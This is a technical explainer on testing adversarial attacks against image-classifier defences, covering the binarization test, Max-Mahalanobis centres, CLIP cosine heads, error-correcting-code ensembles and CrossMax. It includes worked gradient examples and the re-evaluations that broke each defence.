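Even a one-step attack gets a perfect score in this example, although one-step attacks are weak against real defences. A linear head and a planted corner suit signed gradient steps. Passing shows that the attack gets usable gradients through the extractor, but the real defence's adversarial examples may be harder to reach.

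### Results on thirteen defences

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences. For each defence, they tested the attack from the original evaluation and a stronger one that lowered robust accuracy by at least 12%. Ten of the defences are plain classifiers, and the other three also have a detector that rejects suspicious images. Zimmermann and colleagues report the following passes and failures.

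| Defence | Original attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding of pixel values | Fails | Passes |
| k-winners-take-all activations | Fails | Passes |
| Feature scattering | Passes | Passes |
| Restricted hidden space | Fails | Fails |
| Mixup inference | Fails | Fails |
| Teacher-guided curriculum | Fails | Passes |
| Mixed-precision ensemble | Passes | Passes |
| Adversarial interpolation | Fails | Fails |
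| Output-code ensemble | Fails | Passes |
| Class prototypes | Fails | Passes |
| Detector based on confidence statistics | Fails | Passes |
| Detector based on honeypots | Fails | Fails |
| Detector based on feature attribution | Fails | Passes |

Eleven of the thirteen original evaluations fail the test. Other researchers had already broken the defences in nine of those eleven, so these failures confirmed what was known. The other two failures are more convincing evidence that the test works, because nobody had broken those defences when Zimmermann and colleagues ran it.

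One was the teacher-guided curriculum of Sarkar and colleagues, for which the original attack scored 0.04. It missed the planted example on 96% of the images. The low score led Zimmermann and colleagues to the code, where they found a mistake in the handling of batch normalisation. Layers of this type rescale features by an average and a spread, which should be frozen once training is over. In the original evaluation they were not frozen, so the model's behaviour changed while the attack was running. Zimmermann and colleagues froze them and increased PGD from 20 steps to 75. The test score rose to 1.0, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from the published 60.15% to at most 1%. (The other unbroken defence has a detector.)

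Results on the defence of Mustafa and colleagues, which restricts the network's hidden space, show why κ matters. When Zimmermann and colleagues attacked it, the original PGD attack left 32.32% robust accuracy, APGD left 8.16% and FAB left 0.71%. They then varied κ in the binarization test. As the boundary moved closer to the planted example, the R-ASR and the scores of PGD and APGD fell, while FAB's score stayed at 1.0. FAB therefore scored above the other two, in agreement with the robust accuracies, only when the test was hard enough. On other defences FAB is far from the best attack, so a test score applies only to a particular attack on a particular defence.

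### Wrong passes and unexpected failures

Two flawed evaluations passed the binarization test. One was of the mixed-precision ensemble of Sen and colleagues, where the attack itself worked but the evaluation ran it against the label the classifier predicted instead of the true label. When the classifier was already wrong about an image, the attack sometimes changed the prediction to the right answer, and this counted in the defence's favour. The binarization test can't expose this error because the modified classifier is always right about the clean image, so the predicted and true labels are the same. Zimmermann and colleagues compare the test to a unit test, which checks one component but can't show whether the rest of the program uses it properly.

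Feature scattering, by Zhang and Wang, passed because the test was too easy. Random guessing succeeded on more than 75% of the images (the R-ASR), even with 9,999 inner points. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that many more inner points would make the test hard enough, but they didn't confirm this. Under their rule of comparing the score with the R-ASR, the result is better described as inconclusive than as a pass.

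Of the eleven defences whose original evaluations failed the test, seven have stronger attacks that pass it. The stronger attacks on the other four broke the defences but still missed too many planted examples. These four failures appear in the last column of the table, but the abstract doesn't mention them when it says that the stronger attacks pass the test.

There are reasons to think that these attacks could be better. The developers of the attack on mixup inference had noted that it could be improved. The attacks on restricted hidden space and adversarial interpolation came from AutoAttack and were not adapted to the defences. For restricted hidden space, the attack that failed the test was presumably APGD, since FAB scored 1.0, and APGD did miss adversarial examples that FAB found. For the honeypot detector, Zimmermann and colleagues take the imperfect score as a hint that someone may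 find a more powerful attack.

An attack that fails the test can therefore still break a defence. Each adversarial example it finds is real and can be checked directly. The test affects only what the evaluator can conclude from images where the attack found none.

The results show that the test catches most flawed evaluations, but not how often it would fail a sound one, because none of the thirteen defences' original robustness claims survived. The nine stronger attacks that passed offer some reassurance, but a better check would be to run the test with a good attack on a model whose robustness has held up for years, such as an adversarially trained network.

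### Testing attacks on detectors

An attack on a defence with a detector must produce an image that changes the classifier's prediction and that the detector accepts. Many published evaluations dealt only with the classifier. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore designed two versions of the test, regular and inverted, and require an attack to pass both. They assume that the classifier has a linear head but make no assumption about the detector, which they leave unchanged.

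In the regular test, the detector must accept the planted example, so the tester draws boundary points until it accepts one. Some attacks also need an ordinary image of another class to imitate, so the tester draws more accepted images from outside the ε-ball, at 1.75 times ε, and trains the head to put them in class 1 as well. The attack succeeds if it finds a class 1 image within the ball that the detector accepts.

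An attack that ignores the detector can pass this test by luck, because the detector is tuned for the original task and may hardly ever reject anything on the new two-class task. The inverted test removes this advantage by reversing the detector's decisions. The planted example is now one that the detector rejects, and the attack must find another rejected image in class 1. Such images must exist if the detector is of any use.

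Suppose a detector rejects 5% of the class 1 images an attack produces, whatever the attack does. An attack that always fools the classifier but ignores the detector would score about 0.95 on the regular test and 0.05 on the inverted one. If the detector rejected 95%, the scores would be reversed. An attack can score well on both tests only if it can make the detector either accept or reject its images.

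The feature-attribution detector of Yang and colleagues was the second defence that nobody had yet broken. Its original evaluation scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted test, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that the attack targeted only the classifier. The scores sum to 0.89, roughly what one would expect from an attack that usually fools the classifier but doesn't control whether the detector flags the image. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the attack with a version of PGD that raises the classifier's loss while making the image's features resemble those of an ordinary image. The new attack scored 0.99, and robust accuracy fell from the published 99% to below 12%.

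The honeypot defence of Shan and colleagues is unusual among the thirteen because it also plants adversarial examples. Its developers put them into the network as bait, so that a detector could recognise attacks that found them. The defence failed, but Zimmermann and colleagues took up the same idea to test attacks.

### Use since 2022

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, used the binarization test on a defence that combines predictions from several layers of a network. They reduced the model to two classes and set the bias so that random search would not trivially succeed. The attack from the original evaluation passed the test on only 60% of the images. They took this as evidence that the evaluation was too weak, before anyone had a successful attack to compare with, which is how the test was designed to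 be used. They then built a stronger attack, which cut robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.8% to about 11%.

The same report describes a bug that the test might have missed. In an earlier version, the attack could make changes ten times larger than the defence allowed. Such an attack is too strong, so it would probably find the planted example or another image in class 1 and pass the test. The tester would notice the bug only by measuring the distance to the clean image without relying on the attack's code. Zhang and colleagues now save the adversarial examples to disk and use a separate script to check them against the original defence. A binarization test needs the same precaution, since an image outside the ε-ball should not count as a success.

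Other researchers still use different checks. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) verifies its PGD results with the passive indicators of Pintor and colleagues and also runs AutoAttack. These checks are easier to add to an evaluation because they need no modified classifier and no choice of κ. Zimmermann and colleagues have published their code, but few people seem to have adopted it. The GitHub repository had 18 stars and three forks in April 2025.

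*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach with AttackBench, a benchmark that runs gradient-based attacks under the same conditions and ranks them by a measure of how close they come to the best possible result. The ranking helps evaluators choose an attack and can expose a poor implementation of a good one, but it can't guarantee that the top attack will work on a new defence that hides its gradients in an unusual way. The binarization test addresses this directly, because the modified classifier contains the new defence's own extractor.

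### Heads of other kinds

Because the test keeps the extractor and discards the head, it also can't find a fault that exists only in the head. This hardly matters for a linear head, because only the scale of its logits could obstruct an attack, and the tester copies that scale. Other heads may take votes, sort scores or search stored examples, and any of these operations can make an attack fail. A tester who replaced such a head with a linear one would remove the obstacle and then find that the attack works.

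Zimmermann and colleagues avoided this for two of the thirteen defences, the class prototypes and the output-code ensemble, by building replacements of the original kind. They describe this change as straightforward, but write that their tests are "primarily designed to work for defenses that use linear classification readout layers". They don't supply a version for k-nearest neighbours, and recommend that whoever proposes a defence develop a test to suit it.

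## Nearest-prototype heads: the Max-Mahalanobis centre defence

A head that picks the nearest class prototype makes exactly the same decisions as a linear head, although it doesn't look linear. Zimmermann and colleagues still gave the prototype defence of Pang and colleagues its own replacement head. The prototype head differs from a linear head in the size of its scores and in the losses an attacker is likely to try. These differences were enough to make a network with almost no robustness look moderately robust.

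### Fixed centres and a squared-distance loss

Earlier theoretical work had suggested that robust learning needs far more training data than ordinary learning. Pang and colleagues wanted to make better use of the data they had by packing each class's features tightly together, so that every image has many neighbours of its own class. Cross-entropy doesn't encourage this, because it depends only on the differences between logits, and a network can keep lowering it by moving features further and further out.

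The defence replaces the softmax cross-entropy loss with the Max-Mahalanobis centre (MMC) loss, ½‖v − μ_y‖², where v is the feature vector, y the true class and μ_y that class's centre. The centres stay fixed throughout training. In the main experiments they all have length 10, and their directions maximise the smallest angle between any two. Two centres are the ends of a line segment, three form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes, any two centres have an inner product of −100/9, so the squared distance between them is 200 + 200/9, or about 222, and the distance is about 14.9.

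The published results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 include these accuracies, in per cent. A targeted attack aims to make the model predict one chosen wrong class, while an untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class.

| Training method | Clean images | PGD, 50 steps, targeted | PGD, 50 steps, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9 | 1 or less | 3.6 |
| Same fixed centres, trained with softmax | 92.4 | 1 or less | 9.7 |
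| MMC loss, random centres | 92.3 | 20.9 | 18.4 |
| MMC loss, evenly spread centres | 92.7 | 26.6 | 24.8 |
| Adversarial training, cross-entropy | 83.7 | 69.8 | 47.8 |
| Adversarial training, MMC loss | 83.0 | 67.0 | 53.5 |

The MMC network's 24.8% is about half of what adversarial training achieves, but MMC barely reduces clean accuracy and adds little computation. A deeper network reached 31.4%. Pang and colleagues attributed most of the gain to the tight clusters and the rest to the even spacing of the centres.

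The argument from density is incomplete, because tight clusters in feature space do little to constrain the distances between images. The extractor can still map two nearly identical images to points that are far apart in that space, and an attacker needs only one such pair.

### Why the decisions are linear

As with the squared-distance scores in the AutoAttack example, the term ‖v‖² is common to all classes and cancels. A feature vector v is therefore closer to centre j than to centre k when

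2(μ_j − μ_k)·v > ‖μ_j‖² − ‖μ_k‖².

This is a linear condition on v, and the boundary is the flat surface halfway between the two centres. A linear head with rows 2μ_k and offsets −‖μ_k‖² makes the same decision as the nearest-centre head on every input. The MMC centres all have the same length, so the offsets are equal and the head picks the class with the largest μ_k·v.

Pang and colleagues used this algebra to criticise an earlier method from their own group. That method, the second row of the table, trains with a softmax over the squared distances. Since ‖v‖² cancels in the softmax, the loss can't control how far the features lie from the origin. The two methods have the same centres and decision rule, so their heads are equivalent, and any difference in measured robustness comes from the trained extractor or from the attack.

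The proof holds only if each class has one centre and all classes use the same distance scale. Suppose a head has a cat centre at (3, 0) and a dog centre at (0, 3), and doubles squared distances from the dog centre. The boundary is then a circle of radius 6 around (−3, 6), and the head predicts dog only inside it. Heads that store many examples per class violate the one-centre condition, and their boundaries bend wherever a different example becomes the nearest.

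### Equal decisions, unequal gradients

With cross-entropy over the negative squared distances, the gradient at the features is

2(Σ_k p_k μ_k − μ_y),

where p_k is the probability of class k. The equivalent linear head has exactly this gradient too, so the formula by itself gives an attack no trouble. The trouble is the scale. An image whose features sit on their own centre has a logit of 0 for the true class and about −222 for each of the others. The probability of a wrong class is then about 10⁻⁹⁶, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, and the gradient disappears. On a straight line towards another centre, the features would have to travel more than a quarter of the way before it came back.

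The even spacing of the centres creates another problem for an untargeted attack. Features on the true centre are equally far from the nine wrong ones, so cross-entropy gives the nine equal weight. Its gradient, if rounding doesn't reduce it to zero, points along −μ_y, towards the middle of the arrangement rather than towards any one wrong class. Dividing the logits by a constant restores a gradient lost to rounding, but the nine wrong classes still have equal weight.

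An attacker might therefore drop the softmax and work with distances, but some distance losses are much better than others. For example, with the cat and dog centres, suppose a cat image has features (3.5, −0.5), slightly beyond the cat centre as seen from the dog centre. An attack has to lower the first feature and raise the second.

| Quantity the attack increases | Gradient at (3.5, −0.5) | Direction |
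|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy over squared distances | about (−2 × 10⁻¹⁰, 2 × 10⁻¹⁰) | Towards dog, but tiny |
| ½ × squared distance from the cat centre | (0.5, −0.5) | Away from dog |
| Minus the squared distance to the dog centre | (−7, 7) | Towards dog |
| Squared distance from cat minus squared distance from dog | (−6, 6) | Towards dog, and the same everywhere |

The second row uses the training loss as the attack objective. Increasing this loss pushes the features away from the cat centre in whatever direction they are already displaced, and its gradient is zero at the centre itself. The loss is also a poor measure of success, because the head still predicts cat at (6, 0), where the squared distance from the cat centre is 9, but predicts dog at (1.4, 1.6), where it is only 5.12. An optimiser could therefore find the largest possible loss and still return a correctly classified image.

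Reducing the distance to a wrong centre is a sounder aim. If the features are closer to that centre than half the distance between centres (about 7.5 in the ten-class network), it must be the nearest. The loss in the last row is the usual margin between two logits, which measures the decision exactly and has a constant, nonzero gradient with respect to the features.

### How the defence broke

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked thirteen published defences and described how they found each attack. They chose the Max-Mahalanobis centre defence to represent defences that replace the cross-entropy loss in training. When a defence does this, they first suspect that attacks still using cross-entropy are badly suited to the new network.

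They found that the largest logit was near 0 and the rest were near −200, which fits squared distances between centres 14.9 apart. (Their text defines the logits as plain distances, which would give about −15.) The pattern reminded them of defensive distillation, so they divided the logits by a large constant, as had worked there. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 24% to 18%. Rescaling can't create new adversarial examples, so the drop showed that the original attack had missed some.

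Tramèr and colleagues then ignored the theory behind the training method and looked only at how the network classifies. It returns the class of the nearest centre, so an attack should move the features to a wrong centre. For each wrong class i they minimised

L(x) = ‖f(x) − μ_i‖²,

where f(x) is the network's output in the space of the centres. Trying every wrong class in turn makes this a multi-targeted attack, which counts as successful if any of the nine attempts changes the prediction. At ε = 0.031, practically the same as 8/255, accuracy fell below 0.5%.

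Tramèr and colleagues write that the original evaluation included no analysis of adaptive attacks and used standard attacks on cross-entropy, but Pang and colleagues do describe adaptive attacks. Their targeted version minimises ½‖v − μ_t‖² for a target class t, which is the loss later used to break the defence, apart from the factor of a half. So the choice of loss, at least as published, can't explain why the original attack left 26.6% accuracy and the later one less than 0.5%.

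The number of targets probably explains much of the drop. The original targeted attack apparently tried one wrong class per image. If attacks on the nine wrong classes each failed independently on 26.6% of images, all nine would fail on fewer than one image in 100,000. Real failures are not independent, but the estimate is low enough that trying all nine classes could still explain the observed drop. The code may also have differed from the description. Tramèr and colleagues studied the source code of every defence, and their starting figure of 24% under cross-entropy is suspiciously close to the 24.8% published for the adaptive untargeted attack.

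Pang and colleagues had also checked for gradient masking with the gradient-free attack SPSA. As they raised the number of samples per estimate from 128 to 8,192, accuracy under untargeted attack fell from 57% to 37%, close to the 36% left by ten-step PGD. They took this agreement as evidence of real robustness. However, they reported that SPSA and PGD used the same objective, which for untargeted attacks was the distance from the true centre. If that objective is poor, both attacks can overestimate robustness even when their results agree closely.

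The break also undermines the comparison between random and evenly spread centres. If true robustness is near zero, the rise from 18.4% to 24.8% may only mean that even spacing makes the network harder to attack with those methods. The break does not cover the networks that combined the MMC loss with adversarial training, since Tramèr and colleagues give no figure for them. Some of those networks' published gains look too large, however. For example, at ε = 16/255 the MMC version kept 45.1% accuracy under 50 untargeted steps and the cross-entropy version 16.0%, although both had trained on attacks at half that distance.

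### The binarization test with two centres

For this defence, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the nearest-centre rule in the replacement head. They assigned one of the original centres to the inner points and another to the planted example, then retrained the last linear layer, which maps features into the space of the centres. The extractor f\* here ends one layer earlier than in the description of the defence. Its output is u, which the linear layer maps to v = Au + c, the point that the head compares with the centres.

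Let μ_a be the centre for the inner points and μ_b the one for the planted example. The head picks the planted class when

s = ‖v − μ_a‖² − ‖v − μ_b‖²

is positive. For centres of equal length this is 2(μ_b − μ_a)·(Au + c), a linear function of u. Some choice of A and c will therefore separate the planted example from the inner points in exactly the cases where an ordinary linear head could.

This example reuses the four images from the previous section, with centres μ_a = (3, 0) and μ_b = (0, 3). The map v₁ = 10.5 − 7.5u₂, v₂ = 7.5u₂ − 7.5 sends the clean photograph and the planted example exactly to their centres, and the other two images near the inner centre.

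| Image | u | v before the shift | Score before the shift | Score with κ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | −18 | −35.973 |
| Inner point | (1.9, 1.1) | (2.25, 0.75) | −9 | −26.973 |
| Inner point | (2.1, 0.9) | (3.75, −0.75) | −27 | −44.973 |
| Planted example | (1.6, 1.4) | (0, 3) | 18 | 0.027 |

Before any shift, the boundary lies at a score of 0, a third of the way from the nearest inner point (−9) to the planted example (18), so κ is 1/3. To raise κ to 0.999, the tester has to subtract 17.973 from every score. The tester can do this by changing the bias c to add δ to v₁ and subtract δ from v₂. This lowers every score by 12δ, so δ must be 1.49775. The planted example moves to (1.49775, 1.50225), which is only slightly closer to its own centre than to the other. Dividing the scores in the last column by 45 gives the scores of the linear head in the previous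 section at the same κ.

The bias shift also helps when the fit is poor. With a thousand inner points and one planted example, a map fitted by least squares gives the planted example little weight and may leave it closer to the wrong centre. As long as the planted example has the highest score, shifting the bias puts it on the right side of the decision boundary.

Under this version of the test, the original attack fails and the improved attack passes. Zimmermann and colleagues plot the scores without giving numbers and don't explain the result, but the example suggests two possible reasons. If the original attack used cross-entropy, a score difference of a few hundred would leave it without a gradient. If it increased the distance from the inner centre, it would move away from the planted example. This is because the shift has moved the clean photograph beyond that centre, to about (4.5,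 −1.5), and from there the distance grows fastest in the direction away from the planted example. An attack that moves towards the other centre avoids both problems.

Although the decisions are linear, a tester shouldn't substitute a linear head with moderate-sized logits. Keeping two of the original centres preserves the large score differences that may have defeated the original attack.

The shift also has the side effect of roughly doubling the clean photograph's score difference, from 18 to 36, and moving the photograph off its centre, whereas the real defence trains features to stay close to their centres. This alone may make the test harder than the defence for some attacks. A tester could instead leave c unchanged and require s to exceed 17.973 before the head picks the planted class, which gives the same decisions without changing the distances. It would be worth trying both versions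 when an attack that uses distances fails.

The test also has only one wrong class, because it has only two centres, so it can't show whether an attack chooses well among nine wrong classes. Choosing poorly may have been the original attack's main weakness against the real network.

### Zero-shot heads

Zero-shot classifiers use prototypes that come from text. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pairs of images and captions, has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce vectors in a shared space. To classify photographs, a user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and stores its text embedding t_k. The head picks the class whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image vector v,

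cos(v, t_k) = v·t_k / (‖v‖ ‖t_k‖).

If every t_k has length 1, the cosine between v and t_k is v·t_k divided by ‖v‖, which is positive and the same for all classes. The head therefore picks the class with the largest v·t_k, as a linear head with rows t_k and no offsets would. It is also a nearest-prototype head, because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine.

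The cosine head's gradients also differ from the linear head's. Take v = (2, 1), with cat at (1, 0) and dog at (0, 1). The gradient of the dog score minus the cat score is (−1, 1) for the linear head and about (−0.27, 0.54) for the cosine head. The second is at a right angle to v, so a small step along it turns v without changing its length. This can help an attack, because changing the length can raise the loss without bringing the prediction closer to changing. Halving v, for example, raises the linear head's cross-entropy from 0.31 to 0.47 but leaves the cosines unchanged. CLIP also multiplies the cosines by a learned constant, about 100 in the released models, so a difference of 0.2 between two cosines becomes 20 between logits. An evaluator should therefore check for saturation here too.

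The list of phrases is part of the head, so a robust accuracy measured with one list doesn't carry over to another. Adding a class can shrink the region assigned to an existing class but never enlarge it. A model may predict "cat" throughout the ε-ball when the alternatives are "dog" and "truck", but not after "lynx" is added, even though the image encoder is unchanged.

Encoders remain hard to make robust. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) judges that no defence yet offers a satisfactory combination of scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness for deployed multimodal systems. It considers adversarial training empirically robust, but notes that the method scales poorly with model size and doesn't transfer from one kind of perturbation to another. This assessment concerns multimodal systems in general, so a claim about a particular zero-shot classifier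 would still need its own attack and a test of that attack.

The two-centre test also applies to CLIP with small changes. The tester keeps two of the text embeddings as centres, so that the scores stay in their usual range, and retrains the linear projection at the end of the image encoder. CLIP's projection has no bias, so the tester must add one to set κ. Adding a bias c before dividing by ‖v‖ changes v to Au + c, and the head picks the planted class when (t_b − t_a)·(Au + c) is positive. That condition is linear in u, so κ works as it did for the MMC centres.

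## Ensembles of heads: error-correcting codes and CrossMax

A prototype head makes the same decisions as a linear head, but several linear heads combined by a nonlinear rule generally do not. Each head may be easy to attack while the combining rule hides the gradient. One defence of this kind decodes the heads' outputs with an error-correcting code, and another merges them with a procedure called CrossMax. Both looked robust until attackers bypassed the combining rule, and their original evaluations failed the binarization test.

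### Codewords and a soft decoder

Verma and Swami (2019), in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, gave each class a codeword made of +1s and −1s and trained networks to output the codeword for the class of each image. An ordinary classifier uses a "one-hot" code, in which the codeword for cat has a 1 in the cat position and 0s elsewhere, so any two codewords differ in only two places. Verma and Swami instead used rows of a Hadamard matrix, any two of which differ in exactly half their places. With 16 bits, that is 8 places, and Plotkin's bound implies that any set of ten 16-bit codewords includes two that differ in 8 or fewer.

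Each bit has its own logit z, which the function tanh squashes to a value t between −1 and 1. The decoder multiplies these values by a class's codeword C_k, adds up the products and converts the sums into probabilities:

p_k = max(t · C_k, 0) / Σ_j max(t · C_j, 0).

Suppose the four-bit codewords are (1, 1, 1, 1) for cat, (1, −1, 1, −1) for dog and (1, 1, −1, −1) for truck. A photograph of a cat produces the logits in the first row.

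| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit z | 1.47 | 1.10 | 0.69 | −0.20 |
| t = tanh z | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Slope of tanh at z | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Slope if every logit is ten times larger | 0 | 0 | 0.000004 | 0.07 |

The sum for cat is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 2.1. For truck it is 1.3 and for dog 0.9, so the probabilities are 0.49, 0.30 and 0.21. Cat wins even though the fourth bit is wrong, because that bit is close to zero and lowers cat's sum by only 0.2. If the decoder first rounded every bit to +1 or −1, the three classes would tie, because each codeword would differ from the rounded bits in one position.

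The codeword with the largest sum is also the nearest to t, so this is a prototype head that uses t instead of the features used in the previous defence. But t is not a linear function of the features, so if two codewords differ in more than two places, the boundary between their classes is generally curved in feature space. No linear head can reproduce a curved boundary.

Verma and Swami argued that well-separated codewords force an attacker to change more logits, and therefore to change the image more. They also divided the bits among separate networks with no shared parameters, so that an image that flips one bit would be less likely to flip others. Their results for CIFAR-10, in per cent, include these:

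| Model | Networks | Clean images | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot code, softmax | 1 | 86.4 | 7.0 |
| 16-bit Hadamard code | 1 | 86.6 | 9.9 |
| One-hot code, logistic function in place of tanh | 2 | 87.7 | 10.0 |
| 16-bit Hadamard code | 4 | 88.8 | 51.5 |
| 32-bit Hadamard code | 4 | 89.1 | 57.4 |
| 64-bit Hadamard code | 4 | 89.6 | 60.1 |
| Adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues | 1 | 87.1 | 47.0 |

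Neither the code nor the division into networks achieved much alone, but together they appeared to beat adversarial training.

### How the decoder flattens the gradient

The slope of tanh is 1 − t², where t is its output, so the slope is small when a bit is close to ±1. In the example, the loss gradient at the four logits is about (0.04, −0.09, −0.16, −0.68), so PGD mainly pushes the fourth bit, which is already wrong. If all the logits were ten times larger, the first two slopes would be exactly zero in single precision, because tanh rounds to 1 once a logit exceeds about 9, and nearly all the remaining gradient would be on the fourth bit. Pushing that bit to −1 only produces a three-way tie, so the attack would use its steps on a change that can't make another class win.

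The rest of the decoder causes more problems. The max in the formula has a slope of zero wherever a class's sum is negative. When the bits match cat's codeword exactly, the sums for dog and truck are 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Tramèr and colleagues found that the code took the logarithm of the combined outputs and applied a softmax, and then the cross-entropy loss took another logarithm. If the outputs already add up to 1, the softmax undoes the first logarithm, so the two steps add only rounding errors.

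Verma and Swami considered gradient masking, but argued that accuracy fell rapidly towards zero as ε grew and took this as crucial evidence of real robustness. Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same graph, because accuracy was still nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. At that distance, as Verma and Swami pointed out, an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey square. The classifier must assign the grey square one class, so with ten classes of similar size it can be robust on only about a tenth of the images. The attack had therefore missed many adversarial examples.

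Tramèr and colleagues removed the squashing function from each network and the logarithm from the decoder, and replaced cross-entropy with the Carlini–Wagner loss, a hinge loss. Without the squashing, each class score is essentially a sum of logits with signs taken from the class's codeword, so it is linear in the features. In the example, the difference between the cat and truck scores becomes 2z₃ + 2z₄, and its gradient doesn't depend on how confident the bits are.

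With this attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to below 20%. Three standard improvements to the attack brought accuracy below 5%: targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn, starting from five random points per target, and keeping any adversarial example found along the way instead of checking only the last step.

Numerical problems may be only part of the explanation. The single network with the 16-bit code used the same tanh decoder, yet PGD reduced its accuracy to 9.9%. Perhaps the separate networks had more extreme logits, or it was harder for PGD to change the outputs of several networks at once. Tramèr and colleagues changed the squashing, the logarithm and the loss together, so their results don't show how much each change mattered.

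### A binary ensemble for the test

For the binarization test, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the defence's ensemble of heads with an ensemble of binary heads. The original attack failed the test and the improved attack passed. Zimmermann and colleagues write that a replacement head has the same architecture as the original, but they don't say which codewords the two new classes receive, and this choice can determine the result.

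If a tester gives the two classes opposite codewords, so that every head has to distinguish the planted example from the inner points, PGD has no gradient to follow. The two sums are then always equal in size and opposite in sign, so the max sets the losing sum to zero and the winner has a probability of exactly 1. The cross-entropy loss therefore stays constant until the prediction changes. An attack that works well on the real defence could fail this test because of the tester's choice of codewords.

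Using two of the original codewords avoids the problem. With 16 bits, they agree in eight places and differ in eight. If the outputs for the agreeing bits are close to their correct values, they add about 8 to both sums. The differing bits add some amount D, at most 8 in size, to one sum and subtract it from the other. Both sums therefore stay positive, except that one can reach zero at the extreme, and the probabilities vary smoothly. The heads for the agreeing bits have no classes to separate, because every training point has the same label, so the tester has to fix their outputs near the correct value.

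The tester also has to decide how to set κ. A linear head has a single bias to adjust, but an ensemble has one for every bit, and changing just one has a limited effect because tanh keeps each bit between −1 and 1. The tester could shift all the differing bits towards the inner class by the same amount until the boundary is in the right place, but this can change which inner point is nearest the boundary. Comparing D with a threshold is simpler, but it makes the decoder slightly different from the original.

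The scale of the logits also matters, because multiplying them by a constant can change the decisions of a tanh decoder, unlike those of a linear head. Suppose four bits distinguish the two classes and their logits, counted as positive when they favour the planted class, are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and −1. After tanh they add up to about −0.17, so the decoder chooses the inner class. If the logits are ten times larger, the total is about 1.9 and the decoder chooses the planted class. The tester must therefore match the original range of logits before setting κ and checking that the replacement classifies every training point correctly.

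That check should be applied to the decoder's output. The decoder is right whenever all the differing bits are right, but it can also be right when some of them are wrong. A tester who required every head to be perfect would therefore skip images that have a valid test.

The same choices will arise for newer codes. *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023) criticises Verma and Swami's design because its networks often all work with the full set of classes and so end up similar. It describes a later design by Song and colleagues that uses one network per bit and searches for codewords that make the networks learn different things. *Contrastive ECOC* (2025) proposes learning the codes. Codewords that don't come from a Hadamard matrix may differ from each other in more or fewer than half their places, so the difficulty of the test could depend on which two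 the tester keeps.

### CrossMax

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, built an ensemble from a single network by training a linear head on each of many layers. They had noticed that an image altered to fool the last layer still resembled its original class at most earlier layers, and that attacks on early or middle layers had little effect on other layers. Fooling one layer is therefore not enough to fool the ensemble, but an attacker who knows about the ensemble will target all the layers together.

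Their network receives each picture at four resolutions, with random noise, shifts and changes of contrast and colour. These steps belong to the feature extractor. The head's contribution is CrossMax, which combines the logits in three steps:

1. From each head's logits, subtract that head's largest logit.
2. From each class's values, subtract the largest value that any head gives that class.
3. For each class, take the median of the values across the heads.

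The ensemble predicts the class with the highest result. Fort and Lakshminarayanan use the median for an ensemble of equally good models. For heads on different layers, which differ in accuracy, they use the third-highest value. The idea comes from the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If an ensemble averages its logits, an attacker can fool it by making one head extremely confident in the wrong class. Using the median or the third-highest value limits the influence of any one head.

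In the published results, a combination of three such self-ensembles, without adversarial training, kept about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 48% on the harder CIFAR-100 under the randomised version of AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. The CIFAR-10 figure comes from only 128 images, so its standard error is about four percentage points. With light adversarial training, accuracy rose to about 78% on CIFAR-10 and 51% on CIFAR-100.

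Fort and Lakshminarayanan also tested the two subtractions separately, at ε = 4/255. Robust accuracy was 4% with neither, 4% with only the first and 0% with only the second. With both, it was 22% in the order given above and 0% in the reverse order. They concluded that the order matters and that CrossMax was very probably not masking gradients. But the same pattern would appear if applying the subtractions in the order given above made the gradient misleading.

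### The re-evaluation

In Zhang and colleagues' binarization test of this defence, the original attack passed on only 60% of images. They also plotted how the loss changes around an image and found a surface full of spikes. Most of the spikes disappeared when they used the same random choices for every prediction, but one significant local minimum remained.

They then trained the defence with its released code and attacked 100 test images at ε = 8/255. Each row of the table adds a change to the attack in the row above, except the first PGD row, which is a new attack. The figures are robust accuracies in per cent.

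| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Replace CrossMax with a mean during the attack | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Average the gradient over the defence's randomness | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Tune the steps and averaging, and use a hinge loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

Replacing CrossMax with a mean lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21 percentage points, more than any other change to PGD. Zhang and colleagues optimised each image against the averaged heads, then tested it on the real defence with CrossMax in place. They conclude that CrossMax masks gradients. An average of linear heads is a single linear head on the features of all the layers together, so the attack used a linear head as a surrogate, a method that can also be tried on neighbour heads. It worked well here because the surrogate kept all the defence's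 own heads and changed only how they were combined.

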